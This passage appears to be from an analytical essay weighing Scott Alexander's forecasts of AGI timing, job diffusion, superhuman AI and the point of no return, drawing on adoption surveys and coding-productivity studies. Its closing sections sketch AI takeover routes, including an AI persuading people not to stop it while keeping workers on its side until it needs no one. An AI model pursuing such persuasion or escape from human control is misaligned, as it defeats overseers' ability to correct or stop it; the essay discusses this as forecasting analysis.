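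He also suggests several ways to manage without it. A company could regularly update its model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It could also let the model work with huge collections of files, or train it on the experience of all its copies at once. If ten thousand copies each handled a hundred insurance claims, the next version would have a million cases to learn from, far more than any clerk sees in a lifetime. Pooling experience would probably work well for tasks common to many firms, but less well for learning the habits of a single office, where there are few cases and the employer may not want to share them.

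Kokotajlo argues that AI might automate most AI research without human-like learning and then help invent it. Such automation is plausible for research with clear measures of success, such as making training cheaper, but it would bring AGI soon only if continual learning also had such measures. If testing a new method meant watching an AI work in an office for a year, adding automated researchers could do little to shorten the wait.

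### A limit to today's methods

AI could also hit what Alexander calls "some kind of wall", and he thinks its present weaknesses may be hiding a deeper flaw.

Many people thought pretraining had hit such a wall. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's loss data as evidence against this, and the rapid fall in loss in 2026 does show that pretraining hadn't reached a limit. Loss had been nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025, yet OpenAI's models improved greatly in that period because the company found other methods, such as reasoning. A wall in one method therefore needn't stop progress as a whole.

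Kwa makes a similar point in METR's note. Companies have already scaled up pretraining, learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents and the computing a model does while it answers. He thinks one or two more such methods could keep progress going. He also thinks any reasonable forecasting model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But a forecast based on past trends can't measure how likely progress is to stall, which is what Alexander is unsure about.

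Predictions of a slowdown have also come too early. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI progress on benchmarks would slow within a year or two, because companies couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same pace. A year later, time horizons were still doubling about every four months. His prediction still has a year left, and his reasoning is still sound, since reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of training compute forever.

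The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's trend began in 2019, about seven years before Alexander published his forecast, so the rule implies it will continue until about 2033. This crude estimate gives some support to Alexander's forecast, which puts half the probability of AGI before the end of 2034 and leaves a substantial share for later.

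Nobody can yet assess a hidden flaw, and success on longer tasks is only weak evidence that none exists.

### After 2045

Alexander gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2045 or never. He describes most of this as residual uncertainty, in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". Another reason is what he calls a naive overapplication of the "Nothing Ever Happens" heuristic, the habit of betting against dramatic predictions. He also wants to leave room for the outside view, because some smart people, including the *AI as Normal Technology* team, think such late dates are possible.

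A shortage of compute probably wouldn't cause such a long delay by itself. Even in the slowdown scenario of METR's simpler model, a leading company's compute would grow several thousandfold between 2030 and 2045. AGI could arrive later than that if growth in chips nearly stopped, or if AI lacked something that neither more compute nor two decades of research could supply. Alexander doesn't name a likely candidate for what AI might lack. His modesty is open to question, since Kokotajlo, who has thought about the same obstacles, gave only a 6% chance in December 2025 that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

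## How long until AI that can do the work does it?

Even after AGI exists, insurers could keep employing claims clerks whose jobs it could do. Alexander's diffusion gap is the time between AGI's arrival and the point when AI does half of knowledge work jobs. In the Astral Codex Ten post, he gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten. He gives no probabilities for longer gaps because he expects the idea of diffusion to be obsolete after that. If a superintelligence were rebuilding the whole economy, for example, few people would care what share of the old office jobs it had taken.

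These figures imply that, if the gap hasn't already ended, the chance of it ending is about 9% in each of the first three years and just under 6% in each of the next seven. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, but Alexander's chance is higher in the early years because he thinks AI could either become superintelligent at organising its own adoption or run into regulations that it isn't smart enough to get past. His most likely scenario, with AGI in 2031 and most jobs automated by the late 2030s, implies a gap of at most about eight years.

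### Is the personal computer a good comparison?

Alexander bases his ten-year estimate on the adoption of the personal computer. By his account, most jobs used PCs only about 20 years after PCs became invaluable for them. He halves this because AI's early adoption has outpaced the PC's on almost every measure, including how quickly the companies that sell it have increased their revenue.

Figures on the number of users support him. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the PC or the internet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a similar comparison for the United States, where 40% of adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs took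 three years to reach 20%. But PCs were expensive, and anyone can try a chatbot for free. Most of those adults also used AI so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by how much people use it.

Revenue is stronger evidence, because customers don't usually keep paying for things they never use. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that the major AI companies' combined annual revenue grew more than tenfold in two years. However, AI's lead over the PC is partly due to AI companies selling over the internet to people who already have computers, whereas PC makers had to build and ship machines to people who had never owned one.

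A bigger problem is that the two periods have different endpoints. Alexander's 20 years end when most jobs use a PC, but the diffusion gap ends when AI does half the jobs. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of people using generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025, so by the PC's standard, AI has nearly finished spreading before AGI has arrived. Replacing a clerk could take much longer than giving the clerk a computer, because someone has to decide what to do with the clerk.

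On the other hand, when AGI arrives, many firms will already have contracts with AI companies, and their staff will be used to AI. Ten years is a reasonable guess given the considerations on both sides, but the history of the PC gives little reason to prefer it to five or twenty.

### Could AGI manage its own adoption?

A company that adopted computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, and it might not have wanted to hire all the people this required. AGI could do their work itself. Alexander imagines a company signing a contract one day and the AI starting to connect itself to the company's systems the next. The AI could also plan how to train the staff to use it.

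AI companies already employ people to help customers fit AI into their operations. OpenAI's "Forward Deployed Engineers" do this for John Deere, among others, according to AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that Narayanan and Kapoor named after their essay. These engineers are knowledge workers, so AGI could probably do much of their work, in thousands of firms at once. Electricity and the PC could not install themselves, so this is Alexander's best reason for expecting firms to adopt AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

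But some of the delay comes from decisions rather than labour. An insurer would have to decide whether to let the AI see medical records, and who pays if it approves a fraudulent claim. AGI could draft rules on both questions in minutes, but the board, the regulator and the staff might argue about them for a year.

Employers may also be reluctant to fire people. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten said their company no longer hires junior engineers but will probably keep the ones it has, because firing people "really really sucks". At such a company, AI takes over jobs only as fast as people leave. If a tenth of the remaining staff left each year and AI replaced everyone who left, it would take between six and seven years for AI to take over half the jobs.

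Alexander thinks self-managed adoption will matter more than any other factor once AI is superintelligent. His median for AI surpassing the top human geniuses is four years after AGI, so on his forecast this will probably happen before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. A gap of under three years between AI being able to do the work and doing it would therefore usually require either very fast progress beyond AGI or employers who replace people much more quickly than this commenter's.

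### Regulation and Waymo

Alexander calls regulation a very strong argument for a longer gap. It accounts for much of the probability he gives to a gap of more than three years, and almost all of what he gives to more than ten. But he points out that regulation has delayed even Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, by only about five years. AI won't need government approval to do some kinds of jobs, and he expects its success in those to provide the evidence that wins approval for other jobs.

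Waymo is a less reassuring example than it seems. Alexander's estimate of five years covers only the delay that regulators caused, not the time needed to replace drivers. Waymo is still far from doing half of the driving that Americans pay for. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand each round of road testing. Much of that time came before the cars could drive well enough, so it wouldn't count towards a diffusion gap. But if an AI has to learn a risky job by doing it, the time it takes to become able is hard to separate from the time it takes to get permission.

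Office work is mostly less dangerous than driving, and the diffusion gap ends once AI does half of the jobs. If licensed professions such as law and medicine made up a fifth of knowledge work, regulators could keep AI out of all of them and AI would still reach half by taking five eighths of the rest. A delay of more than ten years would probably require much broader laws, such as a limit on replacing employees with AI. Alexander's argument that good results will win over regulators is weakest for laws like these, because voters who are losing their jobs may want protection however well AI performs.

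### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they divide progress into stages that run at different speeds:

- *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models.
- *Innovation* turns the methods into products.
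- *Adoption* is the decision by a person or firm to use a product.
- *Diffusion* is the wider process by which use spreads, which may require new kinds of organisation, new habits and new laws.

A breakthrough can speed up the first stage without speeding up the others. Products improve through use and attract more use as they improve, but each round takes time. Much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each firm, and privacy rules may stop firms from pooling their knowledge.

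Adoption is slowest in safety-critical uses. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

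Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little productivity from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Large gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more autonomy. By analogy, an insurer that gives its clerks an AI might gain little until it redesigns how it handles claims.

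Faster work may not reduce the need for workers. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can set off an arms race in highly competitive fields such as law. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce ten times as many documents, somebody still has to deal with them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move into tasks that AI can't yet do. The diffusion gap might then never close, because AI could take over all the old jobs without ever doing half of the jobs that exist at any given time.

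Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly, so their argument bears more on the diffusion gap than on the date of AGI. Alexander still cites them as a reason to leave room for AGI after 2045. They give no probabilities, but anyone who fully accepted their view would put the chance of a gap under ten years well below Alexander's 50%.

### Alexander's reply

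Alexander answered the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital needs months of meetings to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says that he and many of his colleagues regularly ask AI to look for problems in a treatment plan. Because AI is general and somewhat humanlike, people can consult it in their work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

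Workers do get around their employers this way. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten whose work computer blocks the usual AI models described using Claude on a personal laptop to look at some public data, which saved about 30 minutes.

Alexander also thinks that AI companies, the government and the military matter far more than the rest of the economy. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. If AI research there led to superintelligence, that superintelligence could help remove the barriers elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. He blames the slow development of self-driving cars on AI's poor data efficiency. AI needs far more examples than a person does, and he points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He expects AI's data efficiency to improve.

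Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that Alexander "mostly talks past us". They distinguish between a technology being available and people using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement can't remove obstacles outside the AI, but admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

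Alexander's reply supports his other forecasts better than it supports his forecast of the diffusion gap. It matters for the point of no return, because AI companies and armies could make AI dangerous long before most offices had changed. But the diffusion gap ends only when AI does half of all knowledge work jobs, and a small group of eager users couldn't bring that about alone. They would have to drive slower competitors out of business, which can happen to a software company but hardly to a tax office. Asking AI to check a treatment plan wouldn't count either, because the doctor is still doing the job.

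Factories' slow adoption of electricity is a better argument against Alexander, though it also has a weakness. People had to work out how to redesign the factories, whereas AGI could help redesign offices, or run new firms that never had the old arrangements.

### What AI has done for programmers

Nobody can measure the diffusion gap yet, because it begins only when AGI arrives. The best evidence on how organisations adapt to weaker AI comes from programming, because programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records.

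*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

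The company met its target after ten months, when the average had risen from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself multiplied output by 1.46, which is less than the total increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. The code changes also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

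Some of the work moved to reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse, but this measure would miss many defects.

Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, although they probably understate a gain that grows over time. The company also did not limit spending on AI, which makes it an unusually favourable case. Even there, the gain in older code projects was only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance, compared with about 44% in projects started since 2022. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point about old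 factories, and suggests that new firms may benefit sooner from AGI.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The combined effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, were:

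| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

The number of new apps also rose in some of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them. The study doesn't cover software that companies make for their own use, so it could miss some of the benefit.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, such as reviewing code. If the two had equal weights, even unlimited AI output would raise the output of that stage by only about 26%. But AGI could do most of the reviewing too, so the bottleneck is good evidence that AI short of AGI will change the economy slowly, and weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. The finding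 by He and colleagues that people need months to learn a new tool may also matter less once AI can do the work without them.

### Business use and employment

Estimates of how many American businesses use AI range from a quarter to more than half. The lowest come from the Census Bureau, which surveys firms of all sizes every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share using AI in any business function rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Large firms are more likely to use it. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated recent averages of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with one to four. Because large firms employ so many people, weighting firms by employment gives a higher figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms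 using AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card company, paid for AI in September. These businesses may not be typical, and the figure leaves out free tools.

Long-term comparisons are difficult because the Census Bureau keeps changing its question. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and fewer firms said yes. In October 2026, an executive order made it replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which could change the answers again.

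All these surveys count a firm as using AI whether it has automated a department or one employee has used it to edit an email. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

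American firms gave similar answers to the Census Bureau. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% said AI hadn't changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it, and 2.0% said AI had decreased it. These are shares of firms, so a few very large employers could cut many jobs without changing the figures much. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

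Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by only 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%. Low job losses so far are consistent with Alexander's forecast, because his timeline for losing half of knowledge work jobs starts when AGI arrives, which hasn't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect low losses so far, so this evidence can't settle the argument.

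Change may also come in bursts. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten thinks most companies ignore new technology until a recession forces them to adopt it. In that case, AI could have little visible effect for years and then replace many workers at once. The sign would be GDP recovering after a recession while unemployment stayed high.

### Would job losses create an underclass?

Alexander gives only a 20% chance that AI creates an underclass lasting longer than a generation. He thinks such a class would exist only from the end of the diffusion gap, when AI has put people out of work, until the singularity, when AI either kills everyone or makes goods so abundant that nobody need be poor. Based on his dates for Bostromian superintelligence, he thinks this period will probably last less than a generation.

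His median estimates put both the end of the diffusion gap and the arrival of that superintelligence ten years after AGI, so there would be no interval between them. But he also gives a 25% chance that the superintelligence takes more than 50 years. In those futures, if AI took half of knowledge work jobs within 20 years of AGI, displaced workers would wait at least 30 years for abundance. His 20% is therefore low unless AI also spreads slowly in many of those futures, or governments support the people it displaces.

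For some people, the interval would also begin earlier than Alexander allows, since the first workers AI replaces may have been out of work for years by the time it does half the jobs. He warns that the underclass "can stay permanent longer than you can stay solvent", and so advises people to prepare.

Abundance might not end the problem either, because the owners of AI might not share the wealth. Alexander replies that passing some of it down is easy if "postscarcity" means anything, and that if democracy survives, politicians will have to offer unemployed voters a plan. He also hopes that ownership will be broad, since many people hold shares in AI companies through their pensions. Their taxes and charity could support everyone else. Some people might still be unhappy at having far less than others, but he thinks superintelligent planners could keep them content.

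When wealth is cheap to produce, its owners can afford to share it, but that doesn't give them a reason to. Workers can now strike or quit, and they would lose that power just as they came to depend on other people's generosity. Votes and pensions could make up for this in a rich democracy with its own AI companies. They would do little for a call-centre worker in a country without such companies, who can't vote for the government that taxes them and probably owns no shares in them.

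## How soon after AGI would AI surpass the best humans?

Alexander's median date for AI surpassing the best people in most fields is six years earlier than his median date for AI doing half of knowledge work jobs. His figures imply about a two-thirds chance that AI surpasses the best people first, assuming that the times from AGI to each milestone are independent and that hazard rates are constant between the figures he gives.

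### Three milestones after AGI

The superhuman gap ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields. The Bostromian superintelligence gap ends when an AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year. In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander gives the example of an AI invented in 2030 that could produce technology typical of 2130 by 2031. The last gap ends at the point of no return, when humans could no longer stop a hostile AI. That point depends on human institutions as well as the AI's abilities.

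| Years after AGI | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman gap | Under 1 | Under 4 | Under 10 |
| Bostromian superintelligence gap | Under 2 | Under 10 | Under 50 |
| Gap to the point of no return | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 50 |
| Diffusion gap, for comparison | Under 3 | Under 10 | Not given |

Alexander's figures imply that the yearly chance of reaching Bostromian superintelligence is about 13% in the first two years after AGI, 5% in the next eight and less than 2% in the forty after that. He apparently thinks that if AI hasn't reached that level within a decade of AGI, a fundamental obstacle is probably preventing it.

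### How long did chess and Go take?

Alexander argues that in many fields, AI has gone from below a child's ability to an expert's within a few years. The gap between experts and the top geniuses is smaller, so AI should close it in less time. He cites chess and Go, where he says computers took only a few years to go from first beating a professional to beating every human.

| Date | Chess | Go |
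|---|---|---|
| November 1988 | Deep Thought beats Bent Larsen, the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a tournament | |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov, the world champion, 3½–2½ | |
| November 2005 | Ruslan Ponomariov beats Fritz, the last known human win over a top program under normal tournament conditions | |
| December 2006 | Deep Fritz beats Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion, 4–2 | |
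| October 2015 | | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, a professional, 5–0 |
| March 2016 | | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
| May 2017 | | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 |

Go fits his description, since AlphaGo took 19 months to get from its first professional opponent to the best player in the world. Chess took eight and a half years even if Deep Blue's victory counts as the end, but Kramnik and Kasparov both drew later matches against strong programs, in 2002 and 2003. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. By that standard, the crossing took about 18 years. The gap in Go would fall between Alexander's 25% and 50% figures. The gap in chess would fall just inside his 75% figure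 if it ended with Deep Blue's victory, and well beyond it if it ended in 2006.

The starting point should also be lower than a grandmaster, because AGI has to match ordinary employees. The comparable moment in chess came when computers first played like ordinary professionals, which AI Impacts puts at a rating of about 2200. A program called Cray Blitz reached that rating in 1981, 16 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov and 25 years before Rybka's rating passed his.

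AI takes even longer to cross the human performance range when the range starts at beginners. It took about 49 years in chess, over 30 in Go (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), and about 21 in the computer game StarCraft (Korzekwa 2020). But progress can be much faster. In image classification, AI took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts 2020).

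In an earlier essay, *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse*, Alexander described the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the difference between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore get from average person to Einstein in a day. Alexander found this convincing until he saw Katja Grace's data, which showed that computers had taken decades to get from mediocre to brilliant in one field after another. He suggested that humans might be so far beyond other animals that even the range among humans is vast. But he also thought that if evolution produced such a range so quickly, intelligence might be easy to scale up once someone has the basic design, as hydrogen bombs are.

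He leaves Grace's data out of his June argument. The data make "a few years" a poor summary of the record, but they don't refute his argument, because most of those decades came before modern machine learning. One reader of the essay offered a useful explanation for the difference between the two games. Chess programs improved steadily because they depended mainly on processing power, which grew steadily, while Go programs needed better algorithms and improved suddenly when these arrived. By this reasoning, the superhuman gap depends partly on how AGI arrives. If a new method, such as one that lets AI keep learning on the job, suddenly makes AI employable, the same method might help it surpass the best humans soon afterwards. If AGI comes from many small improvements, surpassing them is likely to take longer.

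Chess is also evidence that progress needn't slow at the top of the human range. The best program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, a gain of 656 points. By the rating formula, the 2020 program would take about 98% of the points in a match against the 2006 one. A chess program can keep improving without human teachers because the rules determine who has won, but few professions have a similarly clear test of success.

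### Is four years a cautious estimate?

Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Eli Lifland, but he expects a longer gap between AGI and AI that surpasses the top geniuses than Lifland's forecasts imply. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance within three years. By Alexander's figures, AI has about a 43% chance of surpassing the top geniuses within three years of AGI.

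Lifland's forecast covers a larger advance in AI capability than Alexander's, yet Lifland gave it higher odds. It starts from the Automated Coder, which probably comes before AGI because it only has to replace programmers at an AI company. It ends at the group's superintelligence, which is well beyond Alexander's superhuman AI. At virtually all cognitive tasks, a superintelligence's lead over the best humans must be twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

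Some of this optimism came from leaving out the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues added training runs to the simulation, which made very fast progress less likely. If each run took three months, for example, a company could train only four successive generations in a year, however quickly its AI researchers had ideas. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allowed for unforeseen delays by making a quarter of the simulations take at least six months to get from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

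### Mathematics before office work

AI may already have surpassed the best humans in mathematics, although it falls well short of AGI. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day and reported the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

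In December, according to GeekRadar, another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which are spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

That same November, none of the six models Epoch AI tested could do any of its office tasks to the standard it expects of employees. The contrast is understandable, because people judge mathematicians by their best work and clerks by their ordinary work. If an AI writes a hundred proofs of a famous conjecture and a computer rejects 99 of them, the AI has still proved the conjecture. But if it gets ten of a hundred insurance claims wrong, the insurer has a serious problem, especially if someone has to check all hundred to find the ten.

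On problem-solving alone, AI has probably met Alexander's standard of being "obviously smarter" than the greatest living mathematicians. No human has solved problems of this importance at anything like this rate. But mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and build theories that others use for generations, and a list of solved problems is weak evidence of either skill. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

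The gap in mathematics would then be negative, because AI reached genius level before AGI arrived. Other fields could follow the same order. Suppose AI can't do most jobs mainly because it loses track of what it is doing over several weeks. It could become brilliant at self-contained problems in physics, chemistry and programming before that weakness was fixed. Once it was fixed, AGI would arrive, and AI would surpass the best people in many fields at almost the same time.

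AI research could be one of these fields. In August, Halstead noted preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November the whole team expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. A company with such an AI would rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI. If it arrives before AGI, recursive self-improvement will be well under way when the superhuman gap begins.

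All this makes a gap of less than a year more likely than the 25% Alexander gives it. It has less bearing on the longest gaps, because his milestone requires 90% of fields, and many of those have no equivalent of Lean. A computer can't check whether a history of the French Revolution is better than every earlier one, and historians might argue about it for decades. The word "obviously" makes the milestone harder to meet, since an AI could surpass the best historians years before people agreed that it had.

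### Uneven skills and scarce data

One of Alexander's own reasons for a longer gap is that the obstacles that could delay AGI, such as a shortage of compute, might become serious only after AGI arrives. Another is that AI's abilities are "spiky". When an AI first beats experts in some contest, it may be far better than them at some parts of the work and very bad at others. For example, it might get distracted, or start repeating itself and forget the problem. He thinks true genius requires mastering a large bundle of skills, so an AI could win many contests before it counted as a genius.

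Chess supports him here. In his earlier essay, he noted that humans remained better than computers at parts of the game long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and that strong players developed "anti-computer" strategies. Kramnik won two games against Deep Fritz in 2002 by playing for long-term advantages that were too far ahead for the program to calculate. Ponomariov's win, the last by a human, came eight years after Deep Blue's victory. Scientific research needs many more kinds of skill than chess, so similar weaknesses could last longer there.

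The shortage of expert data matters more for surpassing the best humans than for reaching AGI, because an AI that learns by imitating people has nobody better than the best humans to imitate. AI has escaped this limit in mathematics because a computer can check a proof that no human has seen. Experiments can check an AI's ideas in chemistry or medicine, but much more slowly. An AI can test a million attempted proofs in a day, whereas one trial of a dementia treatment may take years.

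### A century of technology in one year

This slowness matters even more for Bostromian superintelligence. Making a century of progress in one year means fitting each ordinary year's progress into less than four days. If 1% of the century is waiting that nobody can shorten or overlap with other work, the waiting alone takes the whole year. Crops have to grow, materials have to age, and builders have to finish one factory before it can make the parts for the next. Simulation could replace some of this waiting, but only where the AI already understands the science well enough to trust the result.

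In Alexander's version of the objection, human technology advances because many people use and tinker with what already exists, and their discoveries lead to the next level. If each level takes more than a year to spread, no AI can advance a hundred levels in a year, however intelligent it is. He answers that progress has already sped up enormously, since humanity discovered more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC.

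Alexander's answer shows that a year can contain a century of progress by an earlier era's standards. But it is weak evidence against the need for tinkering, because the modern world has far more people to tinker and the speedup took six thousand years. A better answer is that the AI could do the tinkering itself. Under his definition, it controls labs and factories, so a million copies could try out each new tool without waiting for customers to buy one. That would remove the delays of human adoption, but physical processes and construction would still take time.

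The definition requires only that an AI could do this if it had the resources. An AI might therefore qualify years before anyone gave it a factory, without anyone knowing. Alexander avoids this problem in his most likely scenario, in which superintelligence appears in labs in the late 2030s and spreads very quickly. His wide range, from under two years to over fifty, is reasonable because the answer depends heavily on how much of technological progress is thinking rather than waiting.

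### When would it be too late to stop AI?

AI could cross the point of no return by becoming able to eliminate humanity at once, or by controlling so much of the government and economy that people could no longer organise to change course before it gained that ability. In a footnote, Alexander adds that the AI must also be able to survive, which requires a plan for producing electricity and running data centres after humans are gone, so an AI that could release a deadly virus but would lose power a week later doesn't qualify.

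Alexander thinks this probably requires either at least superhuman AI and wide diffusion, or Bostromian superintelligence and some unknown amount of diffusion. He says he got his estimates by roughly multiplying some of his other figures, but multiplying them gives lower numbers. By his figures, AI has about a 43% chance of becoming superhuman within three years of AGI and a 25% chance of doing half of knowledge work jobs by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 11%, compared with his estimate of 25%. After ten years, the same method gives 38%, compared with his estimate of 50%.

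AI's spread and its rise to superhuman ability are unlikely to be independent. Alexander argues that a superintelligent AI would be very good at organising its own adoption, so in most futures where AI spreads within three years, it should also quickly become superhuman. But the chance of both can't exceed the chance of the less likely one, which is 25% after three years and 50% after ten. His figures for the point of no return equal these maximums. Either he assumes that AI never spreads that fast without also becoming superhuman, or other routes to that point make up the difference.

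The table shows how likely it must be that routes independent of this one reach the point of no return within three years for the total probability to be 25%.

| Chance that AI is superhuman if it has spread within three years | Chance of both | Chance needed from other routes |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (independent) | 11% | 16% |
| 70% | 18% | 9% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% |

Bostromian superintelligence could account for much of this. By Alexander's figures, it has about a 29% chance of arriving within three years. Even in the first row, that would be enough if slightly more than half of those superintelligences needed hardly any diffusion. The required level of diffusion may also be lower than the one used in the multiplication, because an AI that ran the power grid, the data centres and the army would be very hard to stop even if AI had not replaced most accountants.

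Alexander considers persuasion the easiest route. A superhumanly persuasive AI could convince people not to stop it, perhaps before it had spread widely or become superintelligent in other ways. It could already reach people directly through chatbots. But it would still need people to run the power stations, so it would have to keep them on its side until it could manage without them. During those years, rivals, journalists and other AIs would be arguing against it, and a single visible disaster could undo its work. A 9% chance of this and all the other shortcuts together seems reasonable, but 16% would need a better argument than Alexander gives.

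Alexander's 25% is therefore defensible if we assume moderate correlation and allow for some shortcuts, but the method he describes doesn't justify it. Some people now expect events to move much faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. If hazard rates are constant and the gaps are independent, Alexander's June figures give less than a 2% chance that AI passes both AGI and the point of no return by November 2027.

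## How likely does he think a catastrophe is?

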